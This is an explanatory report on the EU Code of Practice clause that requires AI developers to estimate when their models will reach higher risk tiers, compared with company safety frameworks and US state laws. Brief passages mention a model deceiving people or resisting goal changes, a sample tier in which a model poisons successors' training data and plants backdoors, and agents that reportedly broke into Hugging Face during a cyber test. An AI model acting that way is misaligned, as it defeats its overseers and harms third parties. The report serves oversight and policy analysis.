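# Requirements that AI developers estimate when their models will reach higher risk tiers

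## Risk tiers, safety frameworks and who must report

A risk tier is a level of danger from an AI model that the model's developer describes in advance and ties to particular safeguards. AI companies began publishing documents built around this idea in September 2023. These documents are generally called safety frameworks, though each company has its own title for them. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and nine of the twelve frameworks contained tiers, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

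In July 2025 the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a set of commitments that a developer can sign to show that it complies with EU law. A signatory with one of the most advanced models must define risk tiers and estimate, for each major risk, when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It sends this estimate to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

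### Tiers and the safeguards behind them

Biological weapons are the clearest example. A model below the tier can repeat what a student would find in a textbook, while one above it can give real help towards making and using a known pathogen to someone with a basic scientific education who would otherwise fail.

Three large developers define this threshold in similar but not identical ways, according to wordings collected by METR. OpenAI asks whether the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether the model significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and deploy a weapon. Google DeepMind asks how much additional harm, on a severe scale, to expect once people with low to medium resources have the model. Two of these companies could therefore test the same model in good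 faith and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's next tier up covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or that can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's next tier covers a model that can substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

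The main developers name their tiers as follows:

- **Anthropic** numbered its sets of safeguards as AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on) and now writes of capability thresholds.
- **OpenAI** has two levels, High and Critical.
- **Google DeepMind** has Critical Capability Levels, which it defines separately for each kind of danger.

The same label can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level named Critical. Microsoft applies it to a model that makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop, while OpenAI reserves it for unprecedented threats.

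A tier matters because the developer has promised to take certain steps when a model reaches it. Anthropic (2026) describes the logic as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain capability, stricter safeguards apply. The safeguards are meant to prevent two broad kinds of harm. Someone may talk the released model into helping with something dangerous, or steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it with no protections. For ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, the company addressed the first risk by building classifiers (smaller programs that screen what users type and what the model answers) and the second by tightening security around the weights. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, allowed the company to deploy a model past the threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

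OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Models at High need safeguards before release. Models at Critical also need them during development, because OpenAI regards these models as dangerous even before release.

That second rule took effect in August 2026. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a one-line goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded after a few days of tests that it could not rule out this level of capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It published the news the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an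 era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting eleven days later. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. The tier was not the only cause of the delay, because OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

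The boundaries between tiers are less clear in practice than their definitions suggest. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials gave unclear results, and by the time researchers finished one, more powerful models were available.

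Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how unclear it can be whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the threshold means a doubling in the rate of progress of AI capabilities, not in the productivity of researchers. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November the company told US securities regulators it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Still, anyone checking a predicted crossing date against the real one first has to decide what counts as crossing.

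### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and heavier duties for providers whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act defines a risk as systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that others build on the model.

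Regulators need a quicker test than that, so the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are individual steps of arithmetic. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this class.

Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, and it gets rougher as more companies can afford large training runs. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter pointed this out on the day of publication, in a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the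 threshold, let companies contest the presumption quickly, or look at capabilities directly.

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. None of these duties expressly requires forecasting. The Act also gives little detail on what each duty involves, which the Code is meant to supply. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, but its Safety and Security chapter, which contains the timing estimate, applies only to providers of the most advanced ones.

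Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways. CSET uses a stronger term than the Commission does, "presumption of conformity". The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025 and, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

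In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, and nor were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

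The list does not reliably show which companies must provide a timing estimate. A company that signs all three chapters has no obligations under the safety chapter if none of its models poses systemic risk. Meta has published a safety framework with moderate, high and critical thresholds, but has not committed under the Code to say when it expects to reach the next one.

Signatories covered by the chapter must define their risk tiers in terms of what models can do, though they may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. Otherwise, the company would have no tier left to predict. Because nobody can estimate when a model will reach an undefined tier, this condition also rules out the earlier practice of leaving higher tiers undefined. Anthropic, by its own account,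 had left ASL-4 and everything above it "largely undefined" until it knew more about such models.

The Code contains no official risk tiers, for biological weapons or anything else, so each developer defines its own tiers and forecasts its progress towards them.

### The four specified risks

A signatory has to look for systemic risks of many kinds, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. For most of them it may replace tiers with some other test of what is acceptable. The Code names four for which it may not:

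- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk:** a model makes such attacks or accidents easier to bring about, or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Among the possible causes are deception by the model, resistance to changes in its goals, and its improving itself or building other AI systems on its own.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by discovering vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them.
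- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

These four risks only partly match the categories that developers chose for themselves. Many companies treat the automation of AI research as a separate danger, while the Code places it under loss of control. OpenAI took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of topics for further research. But its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for all four of the Code's risks. Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements alongside its better-known policy. A reader who judges a company's timing estimates against only its most publicised tiers may therefore be using the wrong ones.

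### Why a date matters

Safeguards take months to build, so developers need warning before a model reaches a higher tier. Anthropic was already developing its ASL-3 protections in October 2024 and activated them the following May. A later project, an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons classifiers, took from February to October 2026, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records as ahead of schedule. A developer that learns of a crossing only from its evaluations must either stop work while it builds the safeguards, as OpenAI did in part with Astra, or continue with a model that it cannot yet protect. OpenAI had prepared earlier for biology. In June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High level, it described the safeguards that it was preparing. Governments need time too. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security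 against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies, which no company can arrange in the week after a bad test result.

A timing estimate may not supply the warning. It matters what exactly a signatory has to write down, how a company would arrive at a date, and how accurate past forecasts of this kind have been. It also matters whether the American states that regulate AI developers ask for anything similar, which developers have published an estimate, and what the AI Office can do with the ones it receives. The underlying question is whether a regulator learns anything new from the estimates, or whether companies can satisfy the rule with a paragraph that commits them to nothing.

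## What the EU Code requires the estimate to contain

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Measure 1.1 lists what a signatory's safety framework must contain, including the timing estimate. The estimate is therefore part of a company-wide policy rather than the Model Report on a single model.

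Point (2)(c) of that measure requires signatories to estimate when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" that "exceeds" the top risk tier that any of their "existing models" has reached so far. A signatory must provide an estimate for every systemic risk for which it has defined tiers, and must explain its reasoning. It may give time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on estimates made with other developers. The clause contains nothing else, so its requirements depend a good deal on how one reads individual words.

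### The event to forecast

A signatory with a covered model must make at least four estimates, because the Code requires tiers for the four specified risks. Any further estimates depend on the company's own choices. For example, if it identifies a systemic risk to privacy and defines tiers for that risk, it must estimate when its model will pass the next one. It doesn't have to make this estimate if it concludes that tiers do not suit the risk and sets some other test of acceptability.

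The clause applies to each risk as a whole rather than to each weapon type or tier, which matters most for CBRN. A developer might have separate sets of tiers for biological and nuclear weapons, with its models at the second biological tier and the first nuclear tier. Because the Code treats both as a single risk, a literal reading would let the developer estimate when its models will reach the third biological tier and leave out the second nuclear tier. Loss of control raises the same difficulty, since it covers both deception by a model and the automation of AI research, which may advance at very different speeds. A careful signatory would give a date for each set of tiers, but the text does not clearly require this.

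The words "reasonably foresee" set the standard of judgement, but the Code's glossary does not define them. In ordinary legal usage the test is objective and depends on what a developer with that company's data should foresee, whatever its staff believe. A company whose internal test scores have risen steadily towards a threshold would struggle to defend having no view on when it will get there. However, a breakthrough that nobody could have anticipated does not make an earlier estimate unreasonable.

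On its face, "will have a model" covers any model that exists, even if the company only uses it internally or never releases it. Elsewhere, the Code distinguishes between developing a model, making it available on the market and using it. Other passages support this broad reading. The recitals extend risk assessment to development before release, and a framework must take into account the models that a signatory is developing as well as those it sells. The glossary also counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, so training the public version to refuse dangerous requests does not postpone the date when the model reaches the higher tier.

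In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still internal. If OpenAI's cyber tiers under the Code match those in its Preparedness Framework, its estimate should be compared with the date on which OpenAI had Astra, not the date on which customers did.

"Exceeds" is the most awkward word in the clause, because many companies define a tier as a threshold, which a model reaches once it can do a certain thing. A model comfortably past the threshold already exceeds it in the everyday sense, so a signatory could answer "today" for any threshold it had clearly passed. The sensible reading is that a tier is a band that ends where the next one starts, so a model exceeds its tier when it reaches the next. The glossary supports this reading by tying each tier to "a certain level of systemic risk", as does a recital under which every measure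 is to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating risk. If no model has reached any tier, the natural event to estimate is the first time a model reaches one, though the clause does not expressly cover that case.

A signatory has to give an estimate for only the next tier above its most advanced existing model. If there are four cyber tiers and that model is in the first, the signatory must give a date for the second but not for the third or fourth. Once one of its models reaches the second tier, it must give a date for the third. A new but weaker model does not change which tier needs an estimate.

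### Form and justification

The Code says that estimates "may" consist of time ranges or probability distributions. A range such as "late 2027 to mid-2029" is enough, and no rule limits its width or requires the company to state how confident it is that the date will fall inside. A distribution gives more information. For example, a developer might put the chance of reaching a higher tier at 10% by June 2027, 50% by March 2028 and 85% by the end of 2029 (the figures are invented). A regulator could then prepare for the 10% chance of an early crossing, and anyone could later compare the probabilities with what happened. Both forms are optional, so a single date would also be enough. A phrase with no time attached, such as "not before our next generation of models", probably would not be, because it is hard to call that an estimate of a timeline.

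Signatories may take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers", which is less than adopting them. An aggregate forecast might give the date by which the industry's leader will have a certain capability, while the clause concerns the date for each signatory, so a company six months behind the leader would have to adjust for the gap. A shared forecast also needs a shared threshold, and the companies' tiers differ. At its third meeting, the Commission's Signatory Taskforce considered ways to combine companies' estimates into an industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

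Apart from the estimate itself, the clause requires only a justification, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". The Code uses "including" to introduce a minimum, so the justification must cover at least these. For example, a developer might state how much computing power it expects to have, when it plans its next large training run, and whether it assumes that recent progress will continue. It might add that its tests could miss what skilled users can get a model to do. The clause does not prescribe a method or level of detail.

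The framework as a whole must also be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The AI Office could argue that this standard applies to the forecast too. That argument is plausible but not strong, because the drafters once applied the term directly to the forecast and then removed it.

### How the tier rules shape the forecast

A developer can't clearly estimate when a model will reach a tier unless the tier itself is clearly defined. Measure 4.1 requires tiers to be measurable and based on model capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not reached.

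Under the rule on capabilities, developers estimate when a model will be able to do something, not when harm will occur. A model may be able to break into well-defended systems long before anyone uses it for an attack. A tier defined by a billion euros of damage would depend on criminals, defenders and luck. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains the rule this way, citing feedback that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities.

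The same draft included two sample tiers only to illustrate structure. In the cyber example, a model could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at or below the cost of human experts. In the loss-of-control example, a model sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data and planting backdoors in code. Unlike the cyber example, the sabotage example would not meet the final rule as written, because it describes behaviour rather than a capability. A developer would have to recast it as, for example, the ability to sabotage a training run without detection. That ability is probably also easier to forecast, since ability tends to grow with general skill, while a model's inclination to sabotage depends heavily on how the company trains it.

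Developers may combine capabilities with other measures when they define tiers. If a developer defines a tier partly by the risk that remains after safeguards, good safeguards could keep its models below that tier indefinitely. Its timing estimate would then be a forecast of how diligently it will apply safeguards. A tier defined by capabilities alone gives the developer a clearer event to forecast.

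The "measurable" condition does not require a signatory to name in advance the test, the pass mark or the person who decides. The Code also leaves open whether a model has "reached" a tier once the developer can no longer rule out the capability, or only once tests demonstrate it. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak testing, later gains in capability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. It does not specify whether the margin also brings forward the date when a model counts as reaching a tier. For a threshold as hard to test as Anthropic's for biology, this could shift the date by months.

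The rule on unreached tiers also has a small gap. It requires a tier that "the model" has not reached, whereas the timing estimate starts from the highest tier reached by any existing model. A company could therefore meet the rule for a modest model it is about to release even if a stronger internal model has already passed the highest tier.

### Three hard cases

If a developer's best model has passed the last tier it defined for cyber offence, the developer has to define a new tier, describe the safeguards needed there and estimate when its models will reach it. It cannot abandon tiers for cyber offence, which is one of the four specified risks. For a risk outside the four, it could argue that tiers no longer suit the risk and drop both the tiers and the estimate.

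Measure 1.3 requires a company to assess its framework once it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined". A developer that expects to reach its final tier in three months arguably has such grounds already, and should write the next tier before it needs it. If it waits, its framework will for a time contain no further tier to forecast. OpenAI may face this problem now, because its Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical and the company confirmed in September 2026 that Astra was its first Critical model. If its legal framework uses the same levels, it needs to add one above Critical.

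Redrawing the tiers can also make a forecast hard to judge. Suppose a January 2027 framework predicts that a model will reach tier 3 in mid-2028. That autumn, the developer splits tier 3 in two and finds that its current model already meets the lower half. Whether the forecast was badly wrong or is still open depends on which half counts as the old tier 3. If the developer instead raises the threshold for tier 3, a model that had crossed it may drop back to tier 2, and the predicted event is in the future again.

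The Code permits both changes. The developer must justify the new tiers and record in a changelog how and why it altered the framework, with a version number and a date. It need not convert its old estimate to the new tiers or report whether the event as first defined has happened. Developers can have legitimate reasons to redraw tiers, since tests go out of date and companies learn which capabilities matter. Anthropic's clarification of its AI research threshold in April 2026 shows that rewording alone can change the date when a model crosses the threshold. The AI Office receives each version of a framework, so it can try to compare old and new estimates itself if the definitions are precise enough.

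The last case is a tier so remote that the developer sees no prospect of reaching it. The better reading of "reasonably foresee" is that the developer must still give an estimate, because the clause applies to each risk with tiers, makes no exception for distant ones, and sets no limit on how far ahead an estimate must look. Another reading would let the developer write only that no crossing is foreseeable. "Unlikely before 2035" is an estimate, and the developer can give reasons for it.

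A distant estimate may reflect how the developer spaced its tiers more than how fast the technology is advancing. Measure 4.1 requires one unreached tier but does not regulate the distance to it, so a developer could set the next tier at a fully autonomous weapons programme and truthfully report that it is decades away. A separate duty to justify how the tiers ensure that risks stay acceptable limits this. If the gap is enormous, the same broad description of safeguards covers every model from one slightly better than today's to one just short of catastrophe, which would be hard to defend. The AI Office would do better to challenge the spacing of such tiers than the estimated date.

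Official guidance could settle most of these points, and a recital makes AI Office guidance part of interpreting the chapter. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's online edition, the drafters urged the AI Office to keep providing guidance on compliance and recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

### Other duties to look ahead

Several other measures require signatories to think about future models. None of them requires a date.

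| Duty | Where the result appears | Period | What the signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing estimate (Measure 1.1) | Safety framework | No limit | Estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached |
| Post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5) | No separate document | While a model is on the market | Use best efforts to gather information for the timing estimates |
| Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | Assessment at least every 12 months | Next 12 months | Judge whether the framework suits the models it expects to develop, sell and use |
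| Development outlook (Measure 7.3) | Model Report | Next six months | Describe planned development methods, how later models may differ, and new safeguards |

The "best efforts" in Measure 3.5 apply to gathering the information, not to producing the estimate. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, public leaderboards and searches of known malware. These can reveal that outsiders get more out of a model than the developer's own tests did, which would suggest that the next tier is closer than the developer had thought. But this monitoring begins only when a model goes on sale, so it gives no information about internal models, which will usually cross into a higher tier first.

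The 12-month outlook is for preparation, so a developer that expects to pass a tier in eight months has to consider whether its framework will be adequate by then. Measure 1.3 also requires signatories to keep their frameworks up to date, including the timing estimates. The Code sets no separate schedule for revising estimates, but under this measure a company that learns in March that its date is badly wrong should not wait for the annual assessment in December.

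The outlook in the Model Report is more concrete but contains less about danger, and it need not mention tiers. It covers the techniques and assets that the company intends to use to develop the model further, including help from other AI models, and how later models may differ in capabilities and propensities. It is mainly useful here for checking the estimate in the developer's framework. If the framework estimates that the next cyber tier is three years away, but the Model Report describes a large push on autonomous hacking skills within six months, the developer needs to explain the discrepancy.

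A near date can also be evidence that a signatory must act under Measure 4.2. That measure requires action before proceeding with a model if its risks are unacceptable, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they will "soon" become so. The Code does not define "soon". The possible steps include adding safeguards and restricting or withholding the model. If a company predicts that its model will reach a tier next quarter and has not built the safeguards for that tier, the estimate is evidence that it could foresee an unacceptable risk. Reaching the tier does not in itself make the risk unacceptable, since the safeguards may be ready.

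A recital softens these requirements by providing that information signatories send to the AI Office about future developments and business activities "will be understood as subject to change". A missed date is therefore not in itself a breach. Signatories must still explain the date, though, and the recital would give little protection to an estimate that was contradicted by its own evidence when it was written.

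### How the clause changed in drafting

Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that November, companies would have set warning signs, called "systemic risk indicators", for dangerous capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk. They would then have given "best effort estimates of timelines" for developing a model that triggered those indicators. A separate provision covered risk tiers, and the drafters were still asking the public what the tiers should be. The forecasting clause did not mention ranges, reasons or uncertainty.

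The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, was the broadest version. It asked for a best-effort estimate for "each risk tier" that a signatory had not yet reached, with a statement of uncertainty, and introduced the option of giving the estimate as a range or probability distribution. It also asked companies to describe "intermediary milestones", meaning changes in quantitative indicators that they expected to see before a model reached the tier. This was a good idea because it would help outsiders find out early whether a forecast was on track. For example, a developer might predict that its model would reach a certain score on a virology test a year before it reached the tier. A proposed performance indicator measured the share of unreached tiers that had an estimate, with a target of 100%. Where possible, companies were to define their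 tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", which would have let the AI Office compare their dates.

The third draft, published in March 2025, raised the standard for forecasts but limited them to tiers that depend on specific capabilities. It removed the comparable scale, which the drafters thought contradicted companies' freedom to define their own tiers. It replaced the milestones with a looser duty to use best efforts to track indicators that could provide "early-warning signs". It also dropped the performance indicators, and in the drafting plan that the European Commission published with the draft, the chairs told stakeholders not to expect any in the final Code. In their notes on several other measures, the chairs explained that such indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", in which a company meets the target without serving its purpose.

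The remaining text still required signatories to use "best efforts and state-of-the-art methods" and to put their estimates in quantitative terms where possible. They had to give their assumptions and justifications, as well as uncertainties and the reasons for them. "Reasonably foresee" replaced "expect". A separate measure called for forecasting techniques in the most important evaluations, such as comparing successive generations of models or running scaling experiments, which measure how performance changes with model size or computing power. The stated purpose of the estimates was "to facilitate the preparation of appropriate systemic risk mitigations".

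The final text of July 2025 keeps the reasons, assumptions and uncertainties but drops most of the rest. The estimate now covers only the next tier instead of every capability tier not yet reached. Samwald and colleagues removed the reference to best efforts and state-of-the-art methods, the measure on forecasting techniques, the duty to track indicators and the statement of purpose. For quantitative estimates, they changed "where possible" to "may". Unlike the drafts, the final Code has no notes on changes, so it gives no reason for these cuts.

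Some changes went the other way. All tiers must now rest on capabilities, so a signatory can no longer avoid a forecast by defining its tiers purely by outcomes. Signatories must also include a tier that has not been reached, so there is normally something to predict. The March draft took models "already available on the market" as the baseline, so a company would have had to estimate when a capability would arrive even if its own unreleased model already had it. The final wording, "existing models", corrects that. The option to use industry-wide estimates, previously material for a possible recital, is now in the clause itself. The recital on information that may change and the six-month outlook in Model Reports are new.

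The most important requirement dropped from the March draft is probably the one on learning from past estimates. That draft required companies to ensure that their estimates were "refined and validated over time", for instance by comparing them with historical trends. The final Code only requires signatories to keep their estimates up to date. A signatory can replace an old date with a new one and explain the change in the changelog without examining why the old date was wrong.

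## What US state laws ask for instead

No US state requires AI developers to estimate when their models will reach a higher risk tier, either as a date or as a probability. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report on their models' risks. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the think tank AEI, names no other state with such a law.

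The three laws share most of their definitions. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They cover "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The laws do not include harmful manipulation, which is one of the EU's four specified risks.

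### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for judging "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so tiers are optional, and the assessment concerns what a model can do now. A developer with a single threshold that its models crossed last year could still comply, whereas the EU Code would require it to define a further tier and estimate when its models will reach it.

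The framework must also describe what triggers an update, but the Act lets the developer choose the trigger. A developer could choose to update whenever it expects to cross a threshold within six months, which would require it to forecast, or it could wait for a test result.

The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The only date it must contain is the model's release date.

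The provision closest to a timing estimate concerns models that a developer uses internally. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. The developer may set another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The office can therefore learn that a model has reached a dangerous level well before the public can use it. However, the duty starts with use, so it does not clearly cover a model still in training. The developer also does not have to say when it expects its next model to be more dangerous. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

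OpenAI publicly announced its finding on the cyber capability of its Astra model within a day, but SB 53 would have let it wait until its next quarterly summary and then tell only the state.

The state could also receive a warning by chance through other parts of the Act. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but these reports come after something has gone wrong. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger". An employee could use this protection to pass on an alarming internal forecast, but only if one exists and the employee decides to report it.

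California's legislature wanted early information. Its findings in SB 53 mention a need to "track the frontier" of AI research and alert policymakers to serious risks. But it intended the bill to be narrow. The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a committee analysis for the State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety.

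Under the Act, a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer must also comply with its own framework and may not mislead people about whether it does. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were also reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that breaks any of these rules, or fails to publish or send a required document, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

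### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. For example, it cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

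The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording on thresholds but adds that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle them. That detail doesn't have to include when a developer expects to cross a threshold. As in California, the closest provision is the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, which developers send to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers need the office's agreement to follow a different schedule, and the office may share the summaries with other government bodies.

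New York differs most in what it could require later. The Act authorises the office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would help safety and transparency. Its examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office, but the list is open-ended. A rule requiring timing estimates would fit this wording well, and New York could adopt one without a new law. The office opened registration for large developers ahead of the January deadline, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. A bill introduced in May, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would go further by requiring the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

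Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first state law to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Parts of the law take effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same threshold wording and requires the same kind of internal-use summary. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with these duties, which do not include forecasting. Penalties in the bill's engrossed version, an earlier text that the General Assembly also publishes, match New York's.

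### One approaching tier, three regulators

Suppose a developer covered by all these rules sends its state summaries every quarter and has models in the second of its four cyber tiers. Suppose also that in January 2027 its staff expect a model in training to reach the third tier between July and December.

| 2027 | At the developer | Brussels | Sacramento | Albany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Staff forecast tier 3 for July to December | Estimate for tier 3, with reasons, assumptions and uncertainties | Summary of risks from models in internal use | Same as Sacramento |
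| April | Training continues | Revised estimate if the first is out of date | Next summary, still about existing models | Same as Sacramento |
| August | Tests put the new model in tier 3 and staff begin using it | Updated framework, with an estimate for tier 4 | Nothing until the next summary | Nothing until the next summary |
| October | Internal use continues | No new estimate unless the forecast changes | Summary that includes any assessment of the new model's internal use | Same as Sacramento |
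| December | The company releases the model | Model Report | Published transparency report | Published transparency report |

The AI Office learns in January that the model may be close to the third tier. The two states may not find out until October, two months after the model reached the tier, unless the company volunteers the information or an incident forces a report. If the tier requires safeguards that take six months to build, only the AI Office can ask in time whether the company has started building them.

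The states get their information later, but it is more reliable. An October summary can draw on tests of an existing model, whereas the January estimate is a judgement about one that doesn't yet exist. A state that wanted to know how dangerous today's models are would reasonably prefer the summary, but it is of little use to an official deciding whether to prepare hospitals or power companies for next year's models.

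### When one framework serves both the EU and California

Some developers use one framework for several sets of rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) presented its *Frontier Governance Framework* as covering both SB 53 and the EU Code. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as serving SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". If a company includes its EU timing estimates in a shared framework, they become part of a document that California requires it to publish and follow.

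Under SB 53, the California attorney general could seek a penalty against a company that breaks its own framework, which the law defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. "We expect to reach tier 3 in late 2028" is a prediction, so a company does not fail to comply with it if the model arrives in 2027. "We will review our estimates every quarter and start building tier 3 safeguards nine months before the earliest date" is a protocol, and a company that skipped the review would be breaking its framework. The statute therefore makes a forecasting procedure enforceable only if the company commits to one, and a cautious lawyer might advise leaving that commitment out.

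The ban on misleading statements applies to dates in at least some cases. If a company published "late 2028" while its internal plans assumed mid-2027, the published date would give a false picture of the risk. The good-faith exception would protect an honest and reasonable estimate that turned out to be wrong, but not an estimate the company itself didn't believe.

The company might reply that the ban covers risk "from its frontier models", and that the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with a certain amount of computing power, so a claim about a future model falls outside the ban. This argument is serious but probably not a complete defence, because the ban also covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. An estimated date that is a year too late implies that the company has an extra year to get its safeguards ready.

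A shared document would also make revisions more visible. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any "material modification" to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification. Changing an estimate from 2029 to 2027 could well be material, especially if the company's safeguards depend on the date, though the Act does not define "material". Californians might then see a public explanation for a change that the EU Code only requires the company to record in a changelog.

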